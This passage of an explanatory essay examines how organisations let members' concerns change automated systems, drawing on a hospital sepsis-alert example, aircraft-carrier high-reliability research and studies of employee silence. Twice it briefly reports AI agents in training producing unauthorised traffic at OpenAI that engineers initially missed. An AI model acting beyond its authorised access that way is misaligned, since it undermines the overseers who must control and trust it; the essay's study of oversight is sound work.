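# How members of an organisation can change what its automated systems do: escalation, stop-work authority, dissent, veto and whistleblowing

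## Why an organisation can ignore reasons that its own members see

Many organisations leave routine decisions to automated systems, such as software that ranks patients by risk, screens job applicants or, in the case of AI agents, works through long tasks without asking permission at each step. People still buy these systems, set them up and act on their output, and they sometimes notice that the output is wrong. Organisations have several ways, some far older than AI, to turn what these people notice into a change in the system. An escalation path passes a concern to someone with the power to act on it, and stop-work authority lets anyone halt an operation at once. Other ways include dissent procedures, vetoes and protected routes for whistleblowers. They matter because an organisation can keep running a system unchanged even when its own members see good reasons to change it.

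In an invented example, a hospital runs an automated alert for patients whose condition is getting worse. Every hour the software scores each patient from vital signs and recent blood results. When a score passes a threshold, the software pages the rapid-response team and puts a standard order on the nurse's screen, beginning with fluid through a drip. One of the blood results is creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear. A high creatinine level is a warning sign in most people, but patients on dialysis always have one because their kidneys no longer work properly. Their scores are therefore just under the threshold on an ordinary day, and a small dip in blood pressure after dialysis pushes them over it.

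A nurse on the kidney ward correctly works out that the score counts a permanent feature of dialysis patients as if it were new, and that the fluid can harm people whose bodies cannot get rid of it. She tells the charge nurse, ticks "not clinically indicated" on the screen and withholds the fluid. A week later the alert fires in the same way on another dialysis patient, and it is still doing so a year later.

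Something close to this has happened in a real hospital. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how software at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, flagged an elderly woman for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Her nurse, Adam Hart, saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and warned that routine fluids could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give them anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. In Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), the physician's intervention leads to a slow infusion of fluids instead. The story appears to rest on Hart's own account (the AI Incident Database's *Nurses* page says he reportedly described it, and the hospital declined to comment on the case). In both articles,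 the treatment changed because a physician who happened to be nearby stepped in, and neither article mentions any change to the alert.

*Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center, was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong because it did not account for her patient's leukaemia. Hospital rules required her to follow the protocol unless a physician approved an override (a refusal to follow an automated output in a single case). It is not unusual for a score to leave out what a nurse knows. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* points out that NEWS2, the standard early-warning score in NHS England, uses only vital signs and omits age, frailty and laboratory results. NEWS2 also produces many false positives.

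### Responding to reasons: a person, then a system

The invented hospital lacks what philosophers call reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons for acting differently and to act differently because of them. Philosophers developed this idea for individual people. Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of a 1998 book, made it central to a theory of when people are morally responsible for what they do. On their view, a person is responsible for an action only if it came from a way of deciding that is the person's own and is moderately responsive to reasons.

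*A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) explains "moderate" in two parts. One is receptivity, the ability to recognise that a fact counts for or against an action. Fischer and Ravizza want receptivity to be regular, meaning that there must be a range of possible situations in which the person has sufficient reason to do otherwise and recognises it, and those situations must form an understandable pattern. Suppose you buy a concert ticket for $50. If you would have recognised that $5 million was too much, you have some receptivity. But if you would not also have recognised that $6 million was too much, something is badly wrong with how you decide.

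Reactivity is the capacity to turn a recognised reason into a choice and then into behaviour. Fischer and Ravizza require much less of it than of receptivity. One possible situation is enough, provided that in it the person sees sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise *for that reason*. They think one is enough because a mechanism that can react to any reason can react to all of them. Many commentators have attacked this claim, and Fischer later argued that the theory could do without it. A person can be receptive to a reason but unable to react to it on a given occasion. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, describe an agoraphobic who sees that someone in the street needs help, agrees that he ought to go, and cannot make himself leave the house.

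Todd and Tognazzini also find a problem with the theory. They imagine a man, Tony, who cannot recognise one type of reason, such as other people's pain, but recognises every other type. He recognises reasons regularly enough to satisfy the theory, which does not require perfection. But if pain is the only reason against what he is doing, he has no way to see it, and blaming him seems wrong. They conclude that a person can be blamed only if he can at least recognise the reason actually present. Similarly, a hospital may adjust its alert promptly whenever the heart specialists complain and still have no way of taking in anything about dialysis. A good general record of listening is therefore weak evidence that an organisation can recognise any particular reason.

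Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory from persons to machines and the people around them, to study "meaningful human control". *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on autonomy in British weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for such control.

Tracking is the condition that a system's behaviour varies with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare it to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature and stays still when only the humidity changes. Tracking depends on how the system would behave in other circumstances, so good results so far cannot establish it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies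 without error, but did so by relying on the snow in the background of most wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow "wolf". The invented alert relies on creatinine in the same way, and works on most wards because high creatinine and trouble usually occur together there.

The tracing condition requires that a system's behaviour lead back to at least one person who both understands it and can answer for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overrate the weapon. Together they have the necessary understanding and accountability, but the condition is not met because no one person has both.

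### Responsive people, unresponsive whole

In the invented hospital, the nurse recognises the reason and acts on it as far as she can at the bedside. The charge nurse believes her and would back her again, but doesn't know who maintains the alert. The analyst who maintains it could change the weight on creatinine in an afternoon, and would gladly do so, but he receives only a monthly count of dismissed alerts, without the reasons for dismissing them. The medical director, who approved the alert and answers for it, would order the change if he heard a clear case. But his committee works from reports of harm, and none reach him because the nurse prevents the harm by withholding the fluid each time.

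Everyone in this story would pass Fischer and Ravizza's test, since each would recognise a good reason put in front of them and act on it. But the reason never reaches the analyst or the director. The nurse has the receptivity, the analyst and the director have the relevant reactivity, and nothing connects them. Tracing fails in the same way as it does with the weapon, because the nurse who understands the flaw has no say over the alert, and the director who answers for the alert doesn't know about the flaw. Strictly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that someone be "in the position to understand", and one could argue that the director is, since he could always ask. That seems too generous, because he has no hint that there is anything to ask about.

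Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a system can be under meaningful human control without tracking its operator's reasons, as long as it tracks those of other people in the chain, such as designers or policy-makers. The hospital might therefore reply that the nurse's reasons were never the ones that counted. But the alert doesn't track the director's reasons either. If he learned about the dialysis patients, he would want it changed, so it matches only what he believed on the day he approved it.

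*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes proximal reasons, which bear on a single action here and now, from distal reasons, which are the plans, values and commitments behind it. The alert correctly follows the proximal rule (page the team above the threshold), but on the kidney ward it defeats the distal purpose of getting the right help to patients who are getting worse. The nurse and the director share that purpose. If he had heard her out and kept the setting because, say, it catches a few real emergencies that a less sensitive one would miss, they would be disagreeing about medicine, and she might be wrong.

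In the actual story, she has a duty to the patient but no authority over the alert that keeps endangering the patient. One of the four design properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose is that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on people who work with robot swarms in emergencies, moves in the same direction. It focuses less on whether an operator stays in control than on whether the surrounding organisation and technology sustain people's ability to recognise reasons and respond to them. American nurses have asked for something like both. According to Euronews, the union National Nurses United wants nurses to be protected from discipline when they disregard automated advice, and to have a say in how hospitals use AI. The protection would help a nurse care for the patient in front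 of her, but only a say in how the hospital uses AI could change the alert.

### Five stages and a test

A member is anyone who works in or for the organisation that builds or runs an automated system. A channel is an arrangement by which a member's reason can change what the system does. The reason has to get through five stages.

1. **Notice.** A member recognises that the system is going wrong, and why. This can fail among experts. In May 2026 engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in training and testing, and they did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July, as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, recount.
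2. **Raise.** The member tells someone, or puts it on record, with the reason attached. A tick in a box drops the reason.
3. **Carry.** The reason reaches someone with the power to act on it, and arrives intact.
4. **Decide.** That person weighs the reason and comes to a decision, which may be no.
5. **Take effect.** The running system changes. Liu and Xu give the case of a physician who disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion: if the design stops the correction from going through, they argue, human control is hollow however much formal authority the physician has.

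Rosenbacke and colleagues make a related distinction between technical and institutional control. Technical control is whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that this should happen. The invented hospital has ample technical control, since the analyst needs only one afternoon to make the change.

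A channel works if a member's having a sufficient reason to object would have changed how the system behaved. Like the conditions it is based on, this test concerns what would have happened if the member had had such a reason.

The nurse has a sufficient reason to object to the alert, because the score is wrong about dialysis patients, but the alert still fires on them. It would fire in the same way if the score were right and she had no reason to object. Its behaviour does not depend on her reason, so the channel fails. She noticed the problem and raised it in full with the charge nurse, but what she entered on the screen lost the content. Nobody carried it further, so the director never had anything to decide.

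The word "sufficient" is needed because a system that tracks reasons must also stay unchanged when the reasons for changing it are insufficient. If the analyst loosened an alert every time somebody found the pager annoying, the alert would change in response to complaints whether or not they were justified. The closing phrase, "because of that reason", comes from Fischer and Ravizza's account of reactivity, and it excludes changes that happen by luck. If the supplier's next version happened to drop creatinine from the score, the nurse would have what she wanted, but the channel would be as broken as before.

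In real cases this last part is often hard to settle. Scientific American reports that UC Davis Health tried out the BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest, in a bone marrow transplant unit. Beebe, who was also a union representative, used a right in the union's contract to ask for a formal discussion before the rollout, and nurses questioned whether the device measured anything that would warn of a stroke in time. After about a year the hospital stopped using it. The hospital said the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring, which is close to what Beebe says. But it might have stopped even if no nurse had spoken up, and the published facts are not enough to tell.

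The same difficulty affects any attempt at measurement. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that organisations publish how many decisions changed after a challenge, which they consider a better measure than the number of stops. It is probably the best simple measure available, but it does not show that the challenge caused the change. They also warn that someone may log an objection only after the decision has gone through. It is open to dispute whether an organisation that does well on this measure itself responds to reasons or merely has responsive people in the right places.

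The usual channels repair different stages.

| Channel | What it provides | Stage it mainly repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Override feedback | An operator's refusal to follow one output becomes a report, with its reason | Raise |
| Escalation path | A route to someone with the power to act | Carry |
| Whistleblower route | A protected way to report outside the chain of command, or outside the organisation | Carry, when the people in between are the obstacle |
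| Dissent procedure | A formal record of disagreement and a reasoned answer, without the power to block | Decide, by forcing an answer |
| Veto right | A named person or body can block a decision | Decide |
| Stop-work authority | Any member can halt the operation before others agree | Carry and decide, by skipping both |
| Release gate | The system may not go into use, or continue, until it meets set conditions | Take effect |

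Because the stages come one after another, a strong channel at one stage does little to make up for a weakness at another. For illustration, if four in five good reasons pass each stage, and the stages are independent, about a third pass all five (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). If nine in ten pass each of four stages but only one in ten passes carrying, 6.6% pass all five. Perfecting one of the four stronger stages raises that to 7.3%, while raising the share that passes carrying to one in two brings it to 33%. A hospital that responded to its nurse's problem with a better reporting form would be improving a stage that already worked well.

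Formal procedures help least with noticing faults. The invented nurse saw the fault because she had worked on a kidney ward long enough to know what a normal day looks like there, and because nobody had yet taught her to stop looking once an answer appeared on the screen.

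## High-reliability organisations: how decisions move to the person who knows

The nurse in the invented hospital knew something that nobody with power over the alert knew. Some organisations that do much more dangerous work deal with this by letting the person with the knowledge decide, whatever their rank. Researchers call them high-reliability organisations, meaning that they run hazardous operations with far fewer serious accidents than one would expect.

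The idea comes from the University of California, Berkeley, where Todd La Porte, a political scientist, Karlene Roberts, a psychologist, and Gene Rochlin, a physicist, began working together in the mid-1980s. Most research on hazardous organisations started from disasters such as Three Mile Island and Bhopal. The Berkeley group looked for organisations that could have failed catastrophically many times and hadn't. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) name three in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*: the electricity grid run by Pacific Gas & Electric, air traffic control, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. Roberts's later account of the project, *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, lists the company's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant instead of the grid.

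The group did its carrier research mainly at sea, following two ships, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise, under four captains in all, from training off California to the South China Sea. Roberts explains that questionnaires and formal interviews were of little use because both require the researcher to know roughly what is going on already.

### What happens on the flight deck

An aircraft carrier launches and lands planes on one short, moving runway, among running engines, fuel and live bombs. Much of the crew is about twenty years old, and almost all of it is replaced about every forty months. The researchers found that flying was run less by formal orders than they had expected from the ship's steep official hierarchy.

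People from many units negotiate the next day's flying in person and by phone, working out missions, training hours, maintenance and deck space. Each officer presses for what his own unit needs and resists demands that would make it unsafe. A superior settles the matter by direct order only when they deadlock, which is rare.

Once flying starts, the crew talks constantly over several communication channels at once. Experienced people hardly follow the words but listen for any departure from the routine. For example, the arresting gear uses cables to stop landing aircraft, and for every landing separate teams set its four engines by hand to suit the aircraft's weight and speed. The cable can tear out the tailhook if the engines are set for too heavy an aircraft, and the aircraft can roll off the end of the deck if they are set for too light a one. Crew members repeat the settings in two other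 places, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening.

According to Rochlin and colleagues, even the lowest-ranked sailor on an aircraft carrier's deck has the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations immediately if he sees a danger. He does not need to ask a superior, because events can move too fast for a chain of command. His superiors may later review and even criticise his judgement, but they will not penalise him for being wrong, and they will often praise him in public if he was right. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* quotes a captain of the Carl Vinson as saying, "Every person can save the boat."

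Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods (2022), in *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience*, call the general pattern "nested authority". The organisation runs by rank in routine conditions, but at other times authority shifts towards the people with the information and experience, while senior people keep watching. Roberts describes managers who leave operational decisions to those close to the work and step in only when they see something about to go wrong.

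The sailor who suspends flying skips two of the five stages, carrying and deciding, and his reason takes effect at once. But he can only stop a launch, not order one or rewrite the next day's plan. A sailor who thinks the plan itself is bad still has to get his reason into the negotiation through someone who takes part in it.

### Deference to expertise

Karl Weick, a psychologist who joined the Berkeley researchers early on, and Kathleen Sutcliffe, a management scholar, boiled the findings down to five principles, which they set out in *Managing the Unexpected* (2007):

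- Preoccupation with failure: treat any small lapse as a possible symptom of a larger fault.
- Reluctance to simplify: distrust neat categories and look for people who see the matter differently.
- Sensitivity to operations: pay attention to what the front line is doing now.
- Commitment to resilience: build the ability to contain errors and recover from them.
- Deference to expertise: let decisions go to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank.

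The last of these covers more than the right to halt. Weick and Sutcliffe describe decisions that "migrate" around an aircraft carrier until they reach someone with specific knowledge of the event. The expert is whoever knows about the current problem, and may be someone else an hour later. They distinguish expertise from experience, since a person can do the same work for years and learn little from it.

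Their main example is a planned burn of 300 acres that crews lit in May 2000 at Bandelier National Monument in New Mexico. By early the next morning Mike Powell, who was in charge of the burn, had sent his exhausted people down the mountain and had six left to hold an unexpectedly active fire. At 3 a.m. he asked the regional dispatcher for twenty fresh firefighters. The dispatcher said that he couldn't approve this and would ask his supervisor, who came in at seven. At 7.30 staff at the office took up the request and asked whether the fire had escaped. They were told that it hadn't, and that the firefighters were needed to prevent an escape. The dispatcher replied that he could release a crew only for an escaped fire. The crew arrived at 11 a.m., and by 1 p.m. the fire had escaped. Two days later high winds drove it into Los Alamos, where it destroyed 235 homes and 39 laboratory buildings.

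Weick and Sutcliffe treat the 3 a.m. call as a case of deferring to authority instead of expertise, because Powell was at the fire and knew more about it than anyone in an office. They concede that people still dispute how hard he pressed, and that the dispatcher may not have known that most of the crew had left. If he didn't, the request reached him without the fact that made it urgent, and poor communication was as much to blame as the decision.

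Weick and Sutcliffe also find too much deference in the same fire. Paul Gleason, a firefighter with a legendary reputation, took over from Powell on the Friday morning. They raise what they call a remote possibility, that the others relaxed their own watch because they assumed Gleason would catch anything wrong. An automated system with a good record can have the same effect on the people around it. The charge nurse in Henderson who insisted on the fluids was deferring to software that did not take the patient's catheter into account.

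### How good the evidence is

According to Flight Safety Australia, the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. These counts cover the whole Navy and are not adjusted for how much it flew. Its equipment also changed enormously. Rochlin and colleagues list angled decks, a new optical landing system and radar control among the changes after the 1940s. The sailor's right to halt operations might account for much of the improvement or very little.

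The researchers' best figures are for the arresting gear. By April 1987 there had been 250,000 landings on the Enterprise, which required about a million separate engine settings, with no recorded error that led to the loss of an aircraft. From what experienced crew remembered of the whole fleet, the researchers estimated the rate of serious uncorrected errors at about one in a million. At that rate, a million settings would produce one such error on average, and the chance of none would be better than one in three. The Enterprise's record is therefore consistent with a fleet that rarely makes serious errors, but it doesn't show that the Enterprise was better than other carriers, and it can't show which habit made the fleet reliable. Crews also did not document the errors they caught in time, so nobody could count how often listening had prevented an accident.

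The larger weakness is how the researchers chose their cases. Roberts acknowledges that most work in the field still "selects on the dependent variable", meaning that researchers pick organisations they believe to be reliable and then look for what these have in common. If organisations that suffer disasters also train constantly and talk on several channels, these habits do not explain reliability. Roberts retells a story, which she calls apocryphal, about an artillery crew in which one man stood aside with his arm out and his fist clenched whenever the gun fired. Nobody knew why until a veteran of the First World War explained that the man was holding the horses, which were no longer there. She thinks that high-reliability organisations probably have leftover practices like this too. Someone who copied a carrier without knowing which practices make it reliable might copy some that serve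 no purpose.

The researchers also saw only parts of each organisation. Roberts notes that they studied flight operations, which are only one of a carrier's many complex tasks. Soule, in *HRO 15a Beyond Weick and Sutcliffe*, adds that the original studies left out the ships' propulsion plants and nuclear maintenance, where he worked.

Rochlin and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons are few. The most useful ones come from inside the Navy. When one carrier lost two weeks of preparatory training to save money, it had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. The Enterprise ran onto Bishop Rock off San Diego, perhaps partly because she was taking part in an exercise that combined what were usually two. In a separate note, Roberts says that rules like those on the flight deck would also help on the navigation bridge, which is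 run more formally and traditionally. The article gives no sign that anyone on the bridge saw the danger and kept quiet, so the grounding is not evidence that concerns were harder to raise there than on the flight deck.

A clearer case of silence comes from the submarine Greeneville, which struck and sank a Japanese fisheries training ship in 2001. According to APSF (2003), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, the sonar operator and a control technician did not question their commander's actions, although their job descriptions required them to. By the newsletter's account, the boat went from high reliability to low within hours. A written duty to speak was evidently not enough, and the flight deck's record probably depends partly on habits that the written rule doesn't capture.

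The model combines several practices, and nobody on the carriers varied one while holding the others constant, so there is no estimate of what deference to expertise contributes by itself. Dekker and colleagues report that La Porte concluded in 1996 that the common features might be necessary but not sufficient, and that they were not ready for simple application elsewhere. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on the debate, still treats whether any practices work consistently as the important question.

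### Two objections: system design and politics

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the opposing view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), before the Berkeley group had published anything. He pointed to two features of some technologies, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one part spreads to the next before anyone can step in. At Three Mile Island, operators misunderstood what was happening in the plant, and a small local problem quickly became a crisis. Perrow called such accidents normal because they come from the design of the system and will happen sooner or later, however careful people are.

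He also saw a dilemma about authority. Complexity requires decisions on the spot, by people who can investigate something odd, while tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses, because there is no time to investigate. An organisation with both seems to need two incompatible structures.

Nested authority is a fairly direct reply to Perrow's argument. The carrier switches between strict hierarchy and handing decisions downwards as the situation changes. Roberts argued that continuous training counters complexity, and that redundancy and bargaining counter tight coupling. A defender of Perrow can answer that the successful organisations were less tightly coupled than they looked. Rochlin and colleagues themselves point out that civil air traffic controllers keep aircraft five miles apart and stay well away from the limits, which gives them slack. The argument is hard to settle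 unless someone measures coupling independently of the accident record, because one side can attribute every safe decade to good organisation and the other can attribute it to loose coupling or luck.

The political scientist Scott Sagan shifted the argument from design to politics. For *The Limits of Safety*, he used formerly classified archives to uncover a hidden history of close calls with American nuclear weapons, including several during the Cuban missile crisis. Many people had regarded the management of these weapons as a model of safety. Sagan argued that organisations work under political pressure and that their members try to avoid blame. The people who know about a near miss are often those whom the news would hurt, so an organisation can have an excellent safety record partly because its near misses are forgotten.

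Defenders of the high-reliability view have two answers. Dekker and colleagues say that people in the organisations the Berkeley group studied were unusually willing to report errors, and that the organisations rewarded them for it. Weick and Sutcliffe claim only that errors don't disable these organisations, not that they are free of error, and a history of close calls that never became disasters is at least compatible with this.

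Sagan's objection still seems the stronger one for anyone building a channel, because the Berkeley group's own article supports it. Rochlin and colleagues call the Navy a "can-do" organisation, visibly reluctant to admit that a ship isn't ready until the problems are severe. The Navy protects a sailor who halts a launch, but finds it hard to hear that the ship needs two more weeks of training. A halt takes a few minutes and everyone nearby can see the reason for it, whereas a report of unreadiness costs money, upsets a schedule and reflects badly on the officer who makes it. A good channel for halting launches is therefore poor evidence of a channel for reporting that a ship isn't ready.

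Other critics doubt that reliability is the right goal. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the Berkeley conclusions have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Dekker and colleagues say that a part is reliable if it does its specified job every time, whereas safety depends on how the parts work together. The invented hospital's alert is highly reliable in this sense, because it fires on dialysis patients every time.

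### What happened when hospitals adopted the model

Hospitals have tried harder than most organisations to copy the carriers, and some have published results. Genesis Health System, which serves five hospitals in Iowa, reported that its rate of serious safety events per 100,000 days of care fell to zero over nine years. It defined these events as departures from the standard of care that reach the patient and do more than minor temporary harm. The programme trained new staff to report unusual events and used safety coaches and short team meetings. Risk specialists reviewed each report and could ask the chief medical officer for an investigation.

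A fall to zero would be a remarkable achievement, but there are reasons to be cautious about the figure. Genesis compared itself with its own past, not with similar hospitals that did nothing, so its results would include any general improvement in hospital care over those years. The figure also depends on staff reporting events and specialists judging that they may have been hazards or done harm. Genesis gave physicians no formal training in reporting, and they mostly told nurses about their concerns and left the nurses to enter them. The figure would have fallen in the same way if staff had become less willing to report, or specialists slower to call an event serious.

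At most, the result shows the effect of the whole programme, so a hospital can't use it to decide whether to put its effort into moving decisions to the nurse who knows or into the meetings. A stronger test would introduce one practice at a time, on some wards before others in random order, and would count harm from patients' records instead of staff reports.

### Which of the carrier's conditions hold for software

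The flight deck's rules seem to depend mainly on four features of their setting. The first is that hazards are visible. A sailor who sees a man standing in the wrong place knows without analysis that the launch must stop, and others can see what he saw. An automated system's output usually looks the same whether it is right or wrong, and the harm may be spread thinly over months and many wards. Experts can also miss the significance of what they do see, as the OpenAI engineers did with the unauthorised agent traffic. Hazards are easiest to see where a knowledgeable person can compare each output with the thing it describes, as a nurse can at the bedside, and hardest to see when AI agents work through long tasks with nobody watching.

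Carrier crews also train constantly, and Rochlin and colleagues compare the ship to one huge school. After an ordinary refit, the crew spends weeks practising with single aircraft before building up to normal numbers. An organisation that installs a new version of its software has also changed its equipment, often overnight, and what staff had learned about the software's usual mistakes may no longer be true. Staff can train in this way on automated systems, though it takes up time that the software was supposed to save. The Navy also kept operators logging radar data with grease pencils. Dekker and colleagues note that mixing old and new technology kept people in practice and let operations continue even without electricity. People who can no longer do a task without the system will find it hard to tell when the system does it badly.

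Training also produces the experts to whom decisions can move. On a carrier somebody usually knows the answer, although Rochlin and colleagues doubt that any single person knows all the tasks. ZOG, a computer system on the Carl Vinson, would have needed nearly complete knowledge of the ship's operations to work as intended, and the researchers thought that almost impossible to collect without a special effort. Hospital software can also lack knowledge that a nurse on the right ward has. But with a large AI model, possibly nobody at the developer or the deployer knows why it produced a given output. Deference to expertise then has to mean deference to whoever can judge the output, and that person may not know how to fix the cause of a bad one.

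Shared goals are the third condition. Officers of the same rank compete for ratings, but each gains when the whole ship does well, and the researchers rarely saw anyone hoard information. The staff of one hospital may be in a similar position. The company that builds an AI system and the company that uses it are not, because they have separate customers and revenues, and one of them can lose a contract by admitting a fault. Within a single AI company, people who agree about safety in general may still disagree about delaying a release if the work of some of them depends on its date.

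The last condition is time. The sailor can act alone because there are only seconds to act. Automated systems can leave people much more time than that, or much less. The dialysis alert ran for a year, which was ample time for an argument, so the case for letting one nurse switch it off for the whole hospital is weaker than the case for making sure the director hears her. An AI agent may take a hundred steps while a person is reading the first, so a right to halt it is of little use unless software can hold its next action until someone has looked.

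The rule that nobody is punished for a mistaken halt is easier to copy, and factories and oil companies have adopted versions of it as stop-work authority. It depends on superiors keeping to it even when a mistaken halt is expensive.

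## Raising a concern and getting it to someone who can act

Most people who notice a fault in an automated system, unlike a sailor on a flight deck, have days to decide whether to mention it, and many decide not to.

### Why people keep quiet

*Organizational Silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) offers a theory, without new data, of why employees keep quiet about problems. In this theory, some managers dislike bad news and hold beliefs they rarely state, such as that employees only look after themselves or that disagreement is unhealthy. These managers keep decisions to themselves and set up few ways for employees to give them opinions. Employees tell each other what happened to people who spoke up, and come to agree that doing so is pointless or dangerous. When Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), 85% recalled at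 least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important problem with a superior. The sample is too small to show how common silence is, but it suggests that silence isn't limited to a few timid people.

Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, looked at what goes through people's heads at such moments. They found that employees follow rules of thumb that they have seldom examined:

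- Don't criticise something the boss helped to create.
- Don't speak without solid data or a solution.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Expect speaking up to hurt your career.

Across four studies, these beliefs helped explain who kept silent after accounting for many other differences between people and workplaces. People may therefore act on these beliefs even when their boss would have welcomed the news.

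The demand for solid data is especially hard on someone who works with an automated system. The nurse in the invented hospital understands kidneys well enough to know that the alert is wrong about dialysis patients, but she has seen only a few cases on one ward. The analyst has the figures for the whole hospital but no reason to look at them. If the nurse believes she needs those figures before speaking, she will say nothing. The rule against going over the boss's head does harm later, by stopping a concern from getting past the first manager who fails to act on it.

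Fear only partly explains why people don't raise concerns. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, found that feeling influential was more closely related to whether people spoke up, while feeling safe was more closely related to whether they held things back. If that is right, promising not to punish anyone removes a reason for silence but doesn't give people a reason to speak. The nurse who ticks "not clinically indicated" for the tenth time may have noticed that nothing happened the first nine times, and isn't necessarily afraid of anyone.

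### More reports can be a good sign

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared teams on eight hospital units, expecting the better-led ones to make fewer drug errors. Instead, the units with better leadership and closer working relations had higher rates of detected errors. Her explanation was that people on those units were more willing to admit and discuss mistakes, so more errors came to light. An observer who didn't know the error rates visited the units and also found large differences in how openly people talked about errors.

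Eight units is a small sample, and nobody knows how many errors each unit actually made, so the well-led units might conceivably have made more. Edmondson tested the wider idea in 51 teams at a manufacturing company in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999). Psychological safety is the shared belief that a team is a safe place to take risks with other people, such as asking for help or admitting an error. Teams with more of it did more to learn from their work, and teams that learned more performed better. This too was a correlation, and good performance may also make people feel safe.

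An organisation that counts objections to its automated system has the same problem as the eight units. If overrides with written reasons double after a new manager arrives, the software may have got worse or staff may have become more willing to object. A fall is just as ambiguous, as it was at Genesis Health System. The organisation can separate these explanations by checking a random sample of outputs, which gives an estimate of the system's errors that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report them.

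### Scripts for challenging a superior

Airlines learned early that a trained person can watch a disaster develop without intervening. In *Study of Simulated Airline Pilot Incapacitation*, Harper, Kidera and Cullen (1971) had captains pretend to become subtly incapacitated during simulated landing approaches. In about a quarter of the flights, the aircraft hit the ground because the co-pilot did not take over.

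The two-challenge rule is a response to this problem. A crew member who sees something dangerous says so, and repeats the challenge if the answer is missing or inadequate. If the second challenge also fails, the crew member takes control of the aircraft. The rule sets the number of challenges in advance, so a junior pilot doesn't have to judge in the moment when persistence becomes insubordination. It also makes the challenge less personal, because everyone knows the rule requires it. Hospitals have adopted versions in which the last step is usually to call someone more senior, since a nurse can't take over an operation.

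In *Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule* (2009), Pian-Smith and colleagues put 40 trainee anaesthetists through a simulated birth in which actors playing a surgeon, a senior anaesthetist and a nurse gave them reasons to object. The researchers then taught them the two-challenge rule in a debriefing and ran a second scenario. The trainees got better at challenging the senior doctors, but not the nurse. There was no comparison group, so part of the gain may have come from practice.

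In *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 71 qualified anaesthetists to take a workshop on speaking up either before or after a set of simulated cases. They found no significant difference between the groups in whether people spoke up. Afterwards, participants said that uncertainty about the problem, respect for the other person's experience and the expected repercussions were among the things that had held them back. A script for speaking up can do little for someone who isn't sure that anything is wrong. People working with automated systems are often unsure in this way, since they often can't see why the software produced its output.

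### Engineers with ethical concerns

The nurse objects to a fault that her hospital would want to fix. It is harder to find someone who will act on an objection to a system's purpose. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen, Dabbish and colleagues, 2023) draws on a survey of 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns and interviews with 21. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether the engineer's whole industry should exist, and included military uses, surveillance and advertising. Many of the engineers had recognised a problem without an ethics checklist. They were limited by their own insecure position and their employer's incentives, and even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't get a concern resolved.

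People with concerns were presumably more likely to answer such a survey, so it can't show how many engineers have them. It is better evidence about what happens after an engineer has a concern. Companies that respond by training staff to spot ethical problems are trying to improve something these engineers already did well.

A later study by Widder and colleagues, *Power and Play* (2024), had three corporate teams and one activist team play a game designed to start broad discussions of AI ethics. The game got people talking, but the researchers thought it was unlikely to change any product directly. What people would say depended on who held power in the group and on what they thought was "in scope". Someone who thinks a concern is out of scope may never raise it, however safe the meeting feels. The researchers saw more promise in using the game to help people find colleagues who shared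 their worries, which could help when one person's concern would be easy to dismiss.

### What a direct line adds

After a member raises a concern, it still has to reach someone with the power to act on it. Suppose the nurse's reason has to pass through five steps: she notices the fault, she tells the charge nurse, the charge nurse forwards it to the head of nursing, the head of nursing forwards it to the medical director, and the medical director acts. Compared with the five stages, this splits carrying into two steps and combines deciding and taking effect into one. If each step again has a 0.8 chance of success, regardless of what happens at the others, the chance that the alert changes is 0.33.

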